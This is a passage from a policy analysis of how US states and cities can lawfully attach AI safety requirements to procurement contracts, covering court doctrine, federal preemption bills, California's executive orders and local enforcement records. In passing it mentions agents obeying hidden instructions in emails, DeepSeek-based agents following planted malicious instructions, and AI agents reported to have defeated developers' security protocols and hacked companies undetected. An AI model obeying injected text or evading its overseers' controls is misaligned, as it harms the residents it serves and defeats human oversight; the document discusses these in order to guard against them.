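Polsky and Doty expected technology companies to avoid selling different versions of a product in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Flock's record only partly supports this. The company will make its audit tool, case codes and multi-factor login compulsory for every police customer, including those that never complained. But software makes it easy to give a protection to one city and not to its neighbour, and Flock leaves the retention period and the offence filter to each customer. Its standard terms also link to a separate set of terms for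 particular states.

The protections that spread seem to be those that other customers don't mind. Few police chiefs will cancel because officers must log in with a second code, but many would object if Flock ended searches across agencies, since those searches are one of the main reasons they pay for it. For the same reason, a safety requirement that makes an AI product slower or less capable is likely to remain a local option.

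Other kinds of government buying show that terms can spread much further. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and manufacturers soon built the feature into ordinary machines. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) found that when California cities required their own new buildings to be green, private developers there also adopted LEED, the main green building standard, more often, and local suppliers invested in the skills it required. *Building Out Alternative Fuel Retail Infrastructure* (Corts, 2010) found a narrower effect for clean vehicles. When governments bought vehicles able to run on E85, a fuel made mostly from ethanol, more filling stations began to sell it.

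These cases give some reason for optimism about AI, but they had advantages that AI safety lacks. Energy Star and LEED were published standards with a recognised label, so any buyer could ask for them in one line of a tender. Saving electricity also helps the owner of a computer, whereas much of the gain from a safer benefits agent goes to residents who never chose it. The effects on buildings and filling stations came through local builders and fuel sellers, but a city has no such influence over a lab developing a model in another state.

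The closest AI equivalent would be a published test of something buyers can recognise, such as resistance to hidden instructions, with results that a town clerk could compare across products. A large state could pay for the first version and require it in its own tenders. Other buyers could then ask for the same result at almost no cost to a vendor that had already passed. Without a shared test, a vendor that has passed one county's test of 300 hostile emails will face a different set in the next county, and can reasonably charge for the extra work.

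## What may a US state or city lawfully demand?

If a large state writes a shared test and requires it in its tenders, a vendor that fails may sue. The vendor could argue that the requirement burdens trade between the states, which the Constitution puts under Congress, and also that a federal statute already governs the matter and displaces the state's rule. The state can respond to both that it is buying, as any company might. Lawyers call both defences the market participant doctrine, but courts apply them differently, so a rule can survive one challenge and fail the other.

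### Trade between the states

The Supreme Court has long held that the dormant Commerce Clause bars states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders or excessively burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit applies when a state regulates a market, whereas in *Reeves v. Stake* (1980) the state was doing business in one.

For twenty years Reeves, a concrete company in Wyoming, bought about 95% of its cement from a plant owned by South Dakota. During a shortage in 1978 the plant served South Dakotans first, and Reeves had to cut its production by about three-quarters. A law forbidding private cement makers to sell to Wyoming would almost certainly have been unconstitutional. But in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for South Dakota, by five votes to four, because a state that sells cement may choose its customers as a private seller may. Three years later,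 in *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers*, it let Boston's mayor require that city residents do at least half the work on construction projects the city paid for. The exception for states acting as buyers or sellers therefore also applies to cities, and it covers terms about how a contractor does the job.

*South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) set the outer limit of the market-participant exception. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer do the first stage of processing in Alaska, and South-Central wanted to ship whole logs to Japan. Four of the eight justices who took part concluded that the exception did not protect Alaska, because the state sold timber but was using the sale to control log processing, a different business, after the timber belonged to someone else. Two dissenters found the distinction artificial, since Alaska could lawfully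 have chosen to sell only to companies that already had processing plants there. They had a point, and the four justices' opinion never won a majority, but lower courts have generally followed it.

A state or city that doesn't qualify for the market-participant exception can still win in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The ban was regulation, and it forced farmers elsewhere to change their barns to keep selling there. It survived largely because it treated Californian and outside farmers alike. Any AI safety requirement that applies equally to vendors from every state starts from a similar position.

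### When a federal statute covers the subject

Wisconsin once refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. It barred Gould Inc., a manufacturer, for three years under this rule, over violations by divisions that Gould no longer owned. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the state's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers. Congress had already decided how to punish violations of the labour statute, and Wisconsin was adding its own punishment. The Court acknowledged that a private company could have boycotted Gould for the same reason, but held that "States simply are different from private parties". *Reeves* did not help Wisconsin, because it concerned what a state may do when Congress has been silent.

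The Boston Harbor case, *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), had the opposite result under the same labour statute. A federal court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbour, a ten-year job costing about $6.1 billion. To avoid strikes, the agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the unions, and the agency required every bidder to accept it. Non-union contractors sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them because private developers make such agreements to finish on time and the agency had tailored this one to a single job.

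In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, California's limits on how employers used state money. The state had forbidden employers who received state grants, or more than $10,000 a year from state programmes, to use the money to support or oppose union organising. Employers had to keep records proving compliance, and any that broke the rule had to repay the misspent money plus a penalty of twice that amount. The Court rejected the restrictions because California was trying to change how employers spoke to their workers, which Congress had deliberately left free, rather than to get better work for its money.

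*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) matters most for AI contracts today because Congress acted after the state did. In June 1996 Massachusetts sharply restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government it objected to. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma, which the President could tighten or lift. The Court held unanimously that the federal act displaced the Massachusetts law, even though Congress had not mentioned state purchasing, because a fixed state boycott weakened the President's position in negotiations. A state that signs a typical seven-year AI contract should expect that Congress may legislate before it ends, and word each safety clause so that the rest of the contract stands without it.

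Lower courts have turned these cases into a rough checklist. In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a towing company challenged a Texas city's decision to hire a single firm for all police tows. The federal appeals court ruled for the city after considering whether it was pursuing its own interest in buying a service efficiently, as a private buyer would, and whether the action was narrow enough to rule out a wider policy aim.

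### Applying the cases to three clauses

The Supreme Court has not decided a case about a state's purchases of AI, so what follows is a forecast. It assumes for now that Congress has passed no general AI statute, which was true as of early December 2026.

"The system we buy must pass this test" is the easiest clause to defend. The state is testing a product it will use, much as a bank would test software before giving it access to accounts. The clause avoids Alaska's mistake because it covers only the product the state buys, and the vendor remains free to sell an untested version to everyone else. Requiring a retest before an update is also safe, since the state is still using the product at that point.

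The clause should hold even if a legislature imposes it on every agency at once. A southern California air quality district required public bodies and others to choose cleaner vehicles when they bought for their fleets. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that these rules, as applied to state and local agencies, counted as the government's own buying decisions. The clause could fail, though, if it said "The vendor must run this test on every product it sells," because it would then also cover sales to customers who never asked for the test.

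A requirement that "the vendor must publish a safety framework for all its models" reaches beyond the models the state is buying. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The state has a reasonable interest in whether its supplier is careful, and private buyers often ask for company-wide policies on security or labour. But if California buys seats for one Claude model, requiring the developer to publish plans for models the state will never use looks more like supervising the developer than buying an assistant. Under the *Wunnicke* opinion, the state would probably lose the market-participant exception for that part of the clause. It could still win, as California did when its pork law was challenged, because the clause would not favour local firms.

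A developer might also object on free speech grounds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a federal requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that a government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The objection is weaker for a factual safety document, which is much less sensitive than a statement of belief, but it gives states another reason to limit the clause.

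A state loses little under this limit. It could ask for a framework that covers the model in the system it is buying and any successor. Developers sell the same few models to nearly everyone, so that narrower framework would describe most of what the broader clause was meant to cover.

A refusal to buy from companies that engage in certain conduct anywhere is the hardest rule to present as ordinary buying, because that conduct may have nothing to do with the product. Wisconsin and Massachusetts both wrote such rules, and courts held that federal statutes overrode both. A state is on firmer ground where no such statute exists. Massachusetts might have kept its Burma law longer if Congress had not legislated on Burma, although a lower court had also found that the law intruded on foreign affairs. A state that refused to buy from developers who sell surveillance tools to a foreign government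 would face the same foreign affairs objection. Refusing developers who train on stolen medical records, wherever they do it, would be easier to defend, because a state buying a benefits system has an obvious interest in how its supplier treats such records.

Whether a contract term is lawful can also depend on how the government enforces it. The Port of Los Angeles, which the city owns, wanted trucking companies to display a contact number on each truck and to file plans for parking off the street. It put both terms in contracts, but backed them with criminal penalties for terminals that admitted trucks whose owners had not signed. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Court unanimously held that a federal trucking statute displaced both terms, since a private landlord cannot impose criminal penalties on its tenants. Private buyers enforce contracts by withholding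 payment, ending the contract or charging a sum agreed in advance for each breach. The penalties that the Los Angeles police wanted Flock to pay for sharing data would be easier to defend as an agreed charge than as a fine under a city ordinance.

### What the White House and Congress have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) made the broadest recent attempt to stop state AI laws. Its bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill exempted laws whose main purpose was to streamline procurement, but a state law adding a safety test would have complicated procurement and so would not have qualified. An agency could have argued that a contract term is not a "law or regulation", but a statute requiring that term plainly is. The U.S. Senate drafted a five-year version with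 the same exception for streamlining. Senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget package, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In a December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump instructed his advisers to draft legislation displacing state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He told them not to propose displacing state laws on certain subjects, including "State government procurement and use of AI".

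This protection binds only the advisers who write the proposal. Elsewhere in the order, Trump had the Attorney General set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, had the Commerce Department list "onerous" ones, and made states on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. None of these measures exempts purchasing rules. The order doesn't itself overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365*, and the task force still has to win in court under the cases described above. The threat to funding may deter a state more than a lawsuit would. A plain test of a benefits agent is an unlikely target, partly because the federal government now reserves the right to test the models it buys.

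The resulting recommendations came out in March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes them as nonbinding and says they call for "targeted" preemption. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists preemption of certain state AI laws as one of the recommendations' seven subjects. Reports describe the recommendations as exempting state purchasing from preemption, as the December order required.

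Congress then produced two texts that treat purchasing differently. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would displace state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, under a provision that would expire after three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists laws of general application, common law remedies and rules on using or deploying AI as surviving, but the list does not include procurement. The test clause would probably count as a rule on use. The clause requiring a published framework would be at risk of displacement, because developers write those frameworks about how they build models.

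Many rules are hard to classify as governing either development or use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a law that requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. A state's refusal to buy any model that its developer had not tested before release would be hard to classify for the same reason. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Vendors often leave this information off their FactSheets. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

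The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, saying they aimed to replace what one of them called a "fifty-state patchwork" (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would bar states and cities from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, rather than across model development as a whole: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. Its threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

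The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) does address purchasing. Its rule of construction protects state and local authority to make rules "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". For a state agency, this would probably protect all three clauses from preemption, including the demand for published frameworks, which otherwise clearly falls within the forbidden areas. It would also weaken an argument based on *Gould*, since preemption depends on what Congress intended and here Congress would have stated it. A developer could still argue that a rule about models the state never buys does not govern procurement. The safest drafting would still limit the framework to the purchased model.

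Cities are in a worse position than states. The same sentence names both states and their political subdivisions as having authority to make such rules, but it protects rules on purchases only when "State governments" are the buyers. A city could argue that it is legally part of its state, the view the Supreme Court took in the case over Pittsburgh's absorption of Allegheny. A developer would answer that the drafters mentioned cities separately when they meant to include them. Both readings are plausible, and the sponsors could settle this by adding "or their political subdivisions".

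Even on the unfavourable reading, a city could demand a good deal. A test of whether a permit assistant obeys hidden text has nothing to do with a catastrophe on the scale the bill addresses, so it falls outside the forbidden areas. The bill also protects local rules on how deployers use AI, provided those rules put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. It covers only obligations on companies that build, train or own a model, which probably leaves out a small vendor whose product runs on another company's model. The city most at risk is one that buys directly from a frontier developer and asks for its audit reports or notices of safety incidents.

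That city could still argue that a promise the developer chose to make is not an obligation the city imposed. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), in which a federal law on cigarette labels did not block a claim that a tobacco company had broken its own express warranty. The argument is stronger for a clause the parties negotiated than for one an ordinance requires.

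Passing the FRONTIER Act would also create a new legal risk for the boycott clause. A state might well refuse to buy from any developer that had broken the act, for example by failing to report an incident. Although the state would only be backing up federal law, this is almost exactly what Wisconsin did to Gould. The purchasing exemption might protect such a refusal. A state that wants to avoid a legal dispute could write the reporting duty into its own contract and enforce that instead.

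A Senate draft from September goes further. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on state buyers would depend largely on whether it gained an exemption like the one in the House bill.

Congress may also lack the power to forbid safety tests outright. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case on sports betting, the Supreme Court held that a federal law can displace state law only by regulating private parties, and that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. A statute that only barred states from testing AI before buying it would look a lot like such an order. Congress could probably get around this by making the ban a condition of federal grants.

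### Limits set by the states

Some states also restrict the AI rules their cities can make. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides any local ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation on the use of AI systems. California's frontier safety law overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk. Neither legislature clearly had purchasing in mind. Still, a Texas city would invite a legal challenge if its council passed an ordinance requiring every AI product to pass a test. A purchasing officer who put the same test into one tender would run much less legal risk, because a requirement in a single tender is not an ordinance or a rule.

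The requirement also has to fit the state's bidding rules. Most states make their cities award larger contracts through competitive bidding, traditionally to the lowest responsible bidder whose bid meets the specification. "Responsible" means able and honest enough to do the work. An acceptance test fits these rules easily because it is part of the specification. A city can consider a company's conduct elsewhere when judging whether it is responsible, but only as far as that conduct bears on the job.

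New York City's council passed a law barring large city contracts with firms that did not give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. The mayor refused to enforce it, and the state's highest court sided with him in *Council of the City of New York v. Bloomberg* (2006). The court held that the law conflicted with the state's bidding statute because it would exclude capable low bidders to promote a social policy. It also found that a federal statute on employee benefits displaced much of the law, and rejected the council's defence that the city was acting as a market participant. A city's refusal to buy from AI companies that engage in a given practice anywhere in their business would be similar and could fail on both grounds.

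In 1996 the same court decided two disputes together over state authorities that had required bidders to accept union agreements. It upheld the Thruway Authority's agreement for repairs to the Tappan Zee Bridge because the authority had estimated the savings and considered past labour trouble before adopting it. It struck down another agency's agreement for a cancer hospital because that agency had made no such case beforehand. An agency that wants to reject AI products for failing a safety test should likewise write down its reasons before it publishes the tender. Michigan, for example, could have cited the failure of its fraud detector.

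The test must also leave room for competition. If only one developer's model can pass, a losing bidder will say that the agency wrote the specification for a favourite, so it makes sense for the agency to try the test on several products first and publish the pass mark. When a county or city buys with a federal grant, as many do for benefits systems, federal regulations also forbid "unreasonable requirements" on firms that want to qualify. States can mostly follow their own purchasing rules when they spend the same grants, so a county could find it easier to join a state contract that already includes the test.

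## What have US states and cities required, and was it enforced?

US law gives states plenty of room to test the AI they buy, and California has made the most publicised attempt to use that room. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, describing public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The order's wording falls well short of setting new rules for AI vendors, though some commentators treated it that way.

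### What the California order asks for

Newsom gave the Department of General Services, which runs state purchasing, and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the order creates no immediate obligations for companies, and Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that it does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. An agency that signed a contract in January 2026 could avoid the certifications until 2033 if the contract lasts as long as the average one in EPIC's collection.

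Under the certifications, companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards. Requiring an explanation is slightly better than a tick-box, because a vendor that describes a filter it doesn't have gives the state better grounds for ending the contract. But Newsom did not ask anyone to check the explanations. An opinion piece in Industry Insider, a publication for companies that sell technology to the state, praised the intent but warned that a certification can't guarantee much by itself.

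Newsom named three subjects: illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; harmful bias; and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. He did not mention cybersecurity or AI that deceives its users or exceeds its authority. The departments could add these, since the list is "not limited to" the three subjects and the stated aim is to protect public safety and prevent misuse. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* predicted that contractors would also have to show that they vet AI vendors for security and privacy. But if the departments kept to Newsom's list, a vendor could truthfully sign every certification even if its AI benefits agent obeyed hidden text in emails.

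Newsom also asked for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have "unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". Companies that settle privacy lawsuits before judgment, as many do, would stay eligible. The rule would also need careful drafting, because the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's similar ban on labour-law offenders.

### The dispute over Anthropic

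Another part of the order responds to the US Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to support mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, the designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's technology in defence work. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that a federal district court then blocked the designation.

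Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of this kind. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. Bloomberg Government called this the most consequential clause in the order, because it lets a state official bypass the federal government.

That seems overstated. The designation governed defence work, so California's agencies were already free to buy from Anthropic. The guidance would mostly reassure a purchasing officer who might otherwise drop a vendor to be safe. It probably couldn't help an agency whose federal grant forbids the purchase. It is also unclear whether a review of "new" designations covers Anthropic's, which came before the order. This made little difference, since California signed its statewide agreement with Anthropic three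 months later.

The dispute shows that public buyers can also push for weaker AI safeguards. The Defense Department used its buying power to try to remove a limit that the developer had put on its model. A police department could do the same to a smaller vendor, for instance by refusing to sign a contract unless the vendor removes a block on identifying people at protests.

### After the deadline

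The 120 days ended on 28 July 2026. Newsom had told the departments to submit their recommendations to him but did not require them to publish anything, so they may have met the deadline in private. As of early December 2026, there was no public copy of the recommendations and no evidence of a new certification for vendors to sign.

NationGraph (2026), a company that sells data on government purchasing, reported that the new standards existed and were already changing the market. It counted nine AI tenders in California in the 30 days to 27 August, compared with an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year, and said the increase came from agencies that had been waiting for the rules. But it did not name any document containing the standards. All the buyers it listed are local bodies, such as the Los Angeles building department and the San Diego police, while the order covers contracts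 with the state. California buyers had also issued 17 AI tenders in one month of 2025, before the order existed.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also says that California requires vendors to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, but it is referring to the executive order itself.

Vendors therefore almost certainly sign what they signed before the order. The main form is Standard Form 1000, on which a vendor tells the state whether its product contains generative AI, helping the state find out where it has AI. Industry Insider's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates* reports that officials told vendors at a forum that they would not use the form to disqualify anyone. The same update to the state's guidelines required a risk assessment for every purchase of generative AI, whatever its risk level.

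### Purchasing rules already in force

Other states have rules that already apply, and most of them put the duties on agencies. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act in December 2024. The act set the state's rules on impact assessments and human oversight of benefits decisions, and an amendment in early 2025 put more weight on disclosure, including a state inventory of AI. The act doesn't require vendors to sign anything. An agency may send a vendor questions, but if the answers are poor, the agency can rely only on its contract.

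Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 comes closer to setting a condition of sale. The state's technology department writes policies for high-risk AI, and agencies may not buy or deploy new systems that don't comply, so how much a vendor must do depends on those policies. The act also created a purchasing method in which vendors compete by building a proof of concept. An agency could use it to test how each vendor's agent handles emails with hidden instructions while the vendors are still competing for the contract.

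Texas requires more of vendors, mostly through a rule that wasn't written for AI. State agencies may contract for a cloud service that handles their data only if the state's security programme, TX-RAMP, has certified it. The required level depends on how sensitive the data are, and a vendor can qualify with a federal or GovRAMP authorisation. Like those authorisations, TX-RAMP certification covers only the hosting.

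A 2025 Texas statute directs the state's Department of Information Resources to write minimum standards for government AI systems that make or largely control important decisions about people. Under those standards, agencies have to document a system's known security risks and its performance before they deploy it, and again after a material change. This is close to a duty to retest, which most contracts lack. Its strength depends on how the department defines a material change, which ought to include putting a new model inside an existing product.

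The clearest state security rule for AI is the ban on DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, on government devices. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, issued the first ban on 31 January 2025, shortly after the app became popular in the United States, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Kansas passed a ban that spring in its law on "AI Platforms of Concern". The governors worried mainly that the Chinese government could obtain whatever staff typed into the app, the same worry that had led most states to ban TikTok from official phones.

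These bans are easy to enforce because IT staff can block the app and the website on the devices and networks they manage, without having to define "safe" or test anything. Employees can still use DeepSeek on personal phones, which is harder to prevent.

The bans are less effective against the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a US vendor can run one on American servers and build a product on it. The data would then stay in the country, but the model's weaknesses would remain. In September 2025 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A state that blocks only the app would miss a vendor's product built on DeepSeek unless its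 contract required the vendor to name the model.

| Rule | What a vendor must do | Consequence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| California's Executive Order N-5-26 | Nothing new so far; explain its safeguards in writing if the state adopts the certifications | Undecided |
| New York's LOADinG Act | Nothing directly | None for the vendor |
| Maryland's 2024 act | Meet the technology department's policies for high-risk AI | The agency may not buy or deploy the system |
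| Texas's TX-RAMP | Hold a security certificate for its cloud service | The agency may not sign the contract |
| Texas's 2025 statute on government AI | Supply what the agency needs to document risks and performance | Depends on the state's standards and the contract |
| DeepSeek device bans | Nothing it can do, since the ban turns on who the supplier is | Staff may not use the product on state devices |

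The bans and TX-RAMP have the clearest consequences, and both concern security. None of these rules requires a vendor to pass a test of how its model behaves.

### Borrowing from the frontier laws

States have gone much further in regulating developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with extremely large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to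 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual audits by independent third parties, which start in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In September Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent organisations that assess AI models and systems for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

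None of these laws depends on what the state buys, but a purchasing officer could use all of them. A clause might read:

> The vendor must name the developer and the exact model. It must give the agency the developer's published safety framework, its transparency report for that model, and a summary of the latest independent audit. If the developer reports a safety incident involving the model to any state, the vendor must tell the agency within 72 hours.

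A clerk with no technical training could check compliance with most of this clause in an afternoon. Meeting it would also take the developer little extra work, because it has already written the documents for the regulators. A county in Wyoming, which has no frontier AI law, could therefore ask for the audit that Illinois requires. If the FRONTIER Act passes, a county that buys directly from the developer may lose that option.

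The sentence about incidents adds the most because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records requests. A California benefits office might never learn that the Office of Emergency Services has received a report about the model its agent uses. The vendor might not learn either, because the developer reports to the state and not to its customers. The vendor would need a matching promise from the developer, which a five-person firm would probably struggle to get unless many other customers asked for the same thing.

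The audit summary would be of limited use, because an audit under a frontier law mostly examines how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A developer could pass it even if its model followed instructions hidden in a resident's email. The organisations certified under SB 813 may be able to help, because they can assess whole AI systems as well as models. A small county without the staff to run the acceptance test could ask one of them to do it.

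This will take time. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which these organisations can apply, and until December to complete a first step on the auditors. The profession is also young, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

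Newsom has treated the state's purchasing power differently from its power to make laws. In March he asked for purchasing certifications on bias, illegal content and civil rights. In his September order he asked for advice on changing the state's AI safety laws, citing AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked whether the state could place auditors inside the laboratories, have outsiders verify safety reports, require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and make developers report more cases in which they lose control of an AI.

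The agency had until 16 November to answer, and this time the state published the result two days after the deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under them, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, and could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input.

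These are proposals, and most would need the legislature to act. They are much closer to alignment requirements than anything in the March order, but all would regulate developers. As a buyer, California could have set narrower requirements of the same kind, such as making vendors show that an official can shut down any AI agent the state uses and report any case in which an agent exceeded its permissions. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what becomes of both sets of recommendations.

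### Counting California's high-risk systems

A state can enforce rules on its AI only if it knows which systems it has. A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), officials wrote to 204 state agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

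The answer was wrong. The journalist Khari Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the prison department had been scoring inmates with a program called COMPAS for at least a decade. The state's employment department had used a fraud detector that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year's in 2020.

For the second inventory, the department questioned agencies about their answers and met those that reported a system. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, one in development and one that a university campus had abandoned. Several of the six had been in use during the first survey, so the main change was that the department asked follow-up questions.

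| System | What it does | Who checks its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores prisoners' needs to help choose rehabilitation programmes | Independent researchers, periodically |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts a new felony arrest within three years of release | The University of California, Irvine |
| Parole violation tracking system | Recommends sanctions and whether to discharge someone from parole | The prison department itself |
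| Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | No accuracy check listed |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Estimates whether a student's essay is AI-written | No accuracy check listed |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud | The employment department, with the vendor |

The descriptions mention contractual duties for only two vendors, Proctorio and Turnitin, and in both cases the duty is to protect student data. The university system acknowledges that outside studies have found Turnitin's detector wrongly flagging essays, especially those by non-native English speakers. As a safeguard, a person must review each flagged essay before any discipline, and students can appeal. These protections are useful, but the descriptions mention no responsibility on Turnitin's part for the errors.

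The most careful test on the list is of a system that nobody relies on yet. The Department of Cannabis Control is building a tool on an OpenAI model to judge whether cannabis packaging would appeal to children. It compared the tool's judgements with its own inspectors' on hundreds of images and found them "very comparable", though it gave no figure. It also ran penetration tests and plans to check the model's performance for drift every quarter. This is close to an acceptance test, carried out by a department with a modest budget.

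The inventory still depends on what agencies choose to report, since each agency decides whether its systems are high-risk. Six agencies withdrew seven systems after a second look, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal. Some withdrawals were clearly right, such as that of a security camera system whose AI features were switched off. Johnson lists other omissions, including the state's own AI assistant, Poppy, and everything in the courts and the University of California, which the law exempts. A bill that would have stopped state employees from basing decisions solely on an automated system died in the legislature in May 2026.

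### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt by a US city to enforce a rule on AI. It regulates private employers, not the city's own purchases, but its problems would affect a purchasing rule as well. Since July 2023 an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The fine for a first violation is up to $500, and later fines can be higher.

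In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no published audit may be exempt or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. California's agencies had the same discretion when they reported no high-risk systems.

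The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. That was predictable, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored their applications. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

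The department had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies under the same law and found at least 17 potential violations, which suggests that the department lacked the skill or the time to recognise them. A city that can't tell whether a published bias audit meets its own law would have even more trouble judging a vendor's claim that its agent resists prompt injection.

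A buyer can at least withhold the next payment without going to court, but that doesn't help if nobody has the job of looking.

### Surveillance ordinances

More than twenty US cities and counties have passed ordinances on police surveillance technology. The strongest require a council vote before the police can buy a system. New York City's weaker POST Act of 2020 requires only disclosure. The police department must publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology, and the inspector general for the police must audit its compliance every year.

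The inspector general's first audit, published in 2022, found that the department had issued 36 policies, but many used general, repeated wording. Some covered several technologies at once, so a reader couldn't tell exactly which ones the police had. The policies also did not name the outside agencies that could receive the data. The department had mostly done what the act literally required. The inspector general could recommend more, but the council had given it no power to suspend a technology whose policy was inadequate.

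A purchasing rule could have attached a consequence to the same requirement. If the city had refused to renew a vendor's contract until the police named every agency with access to the data, both the police and the vendor would have wanted the policy finished.

### Has a broken safety term ever ended a contract?

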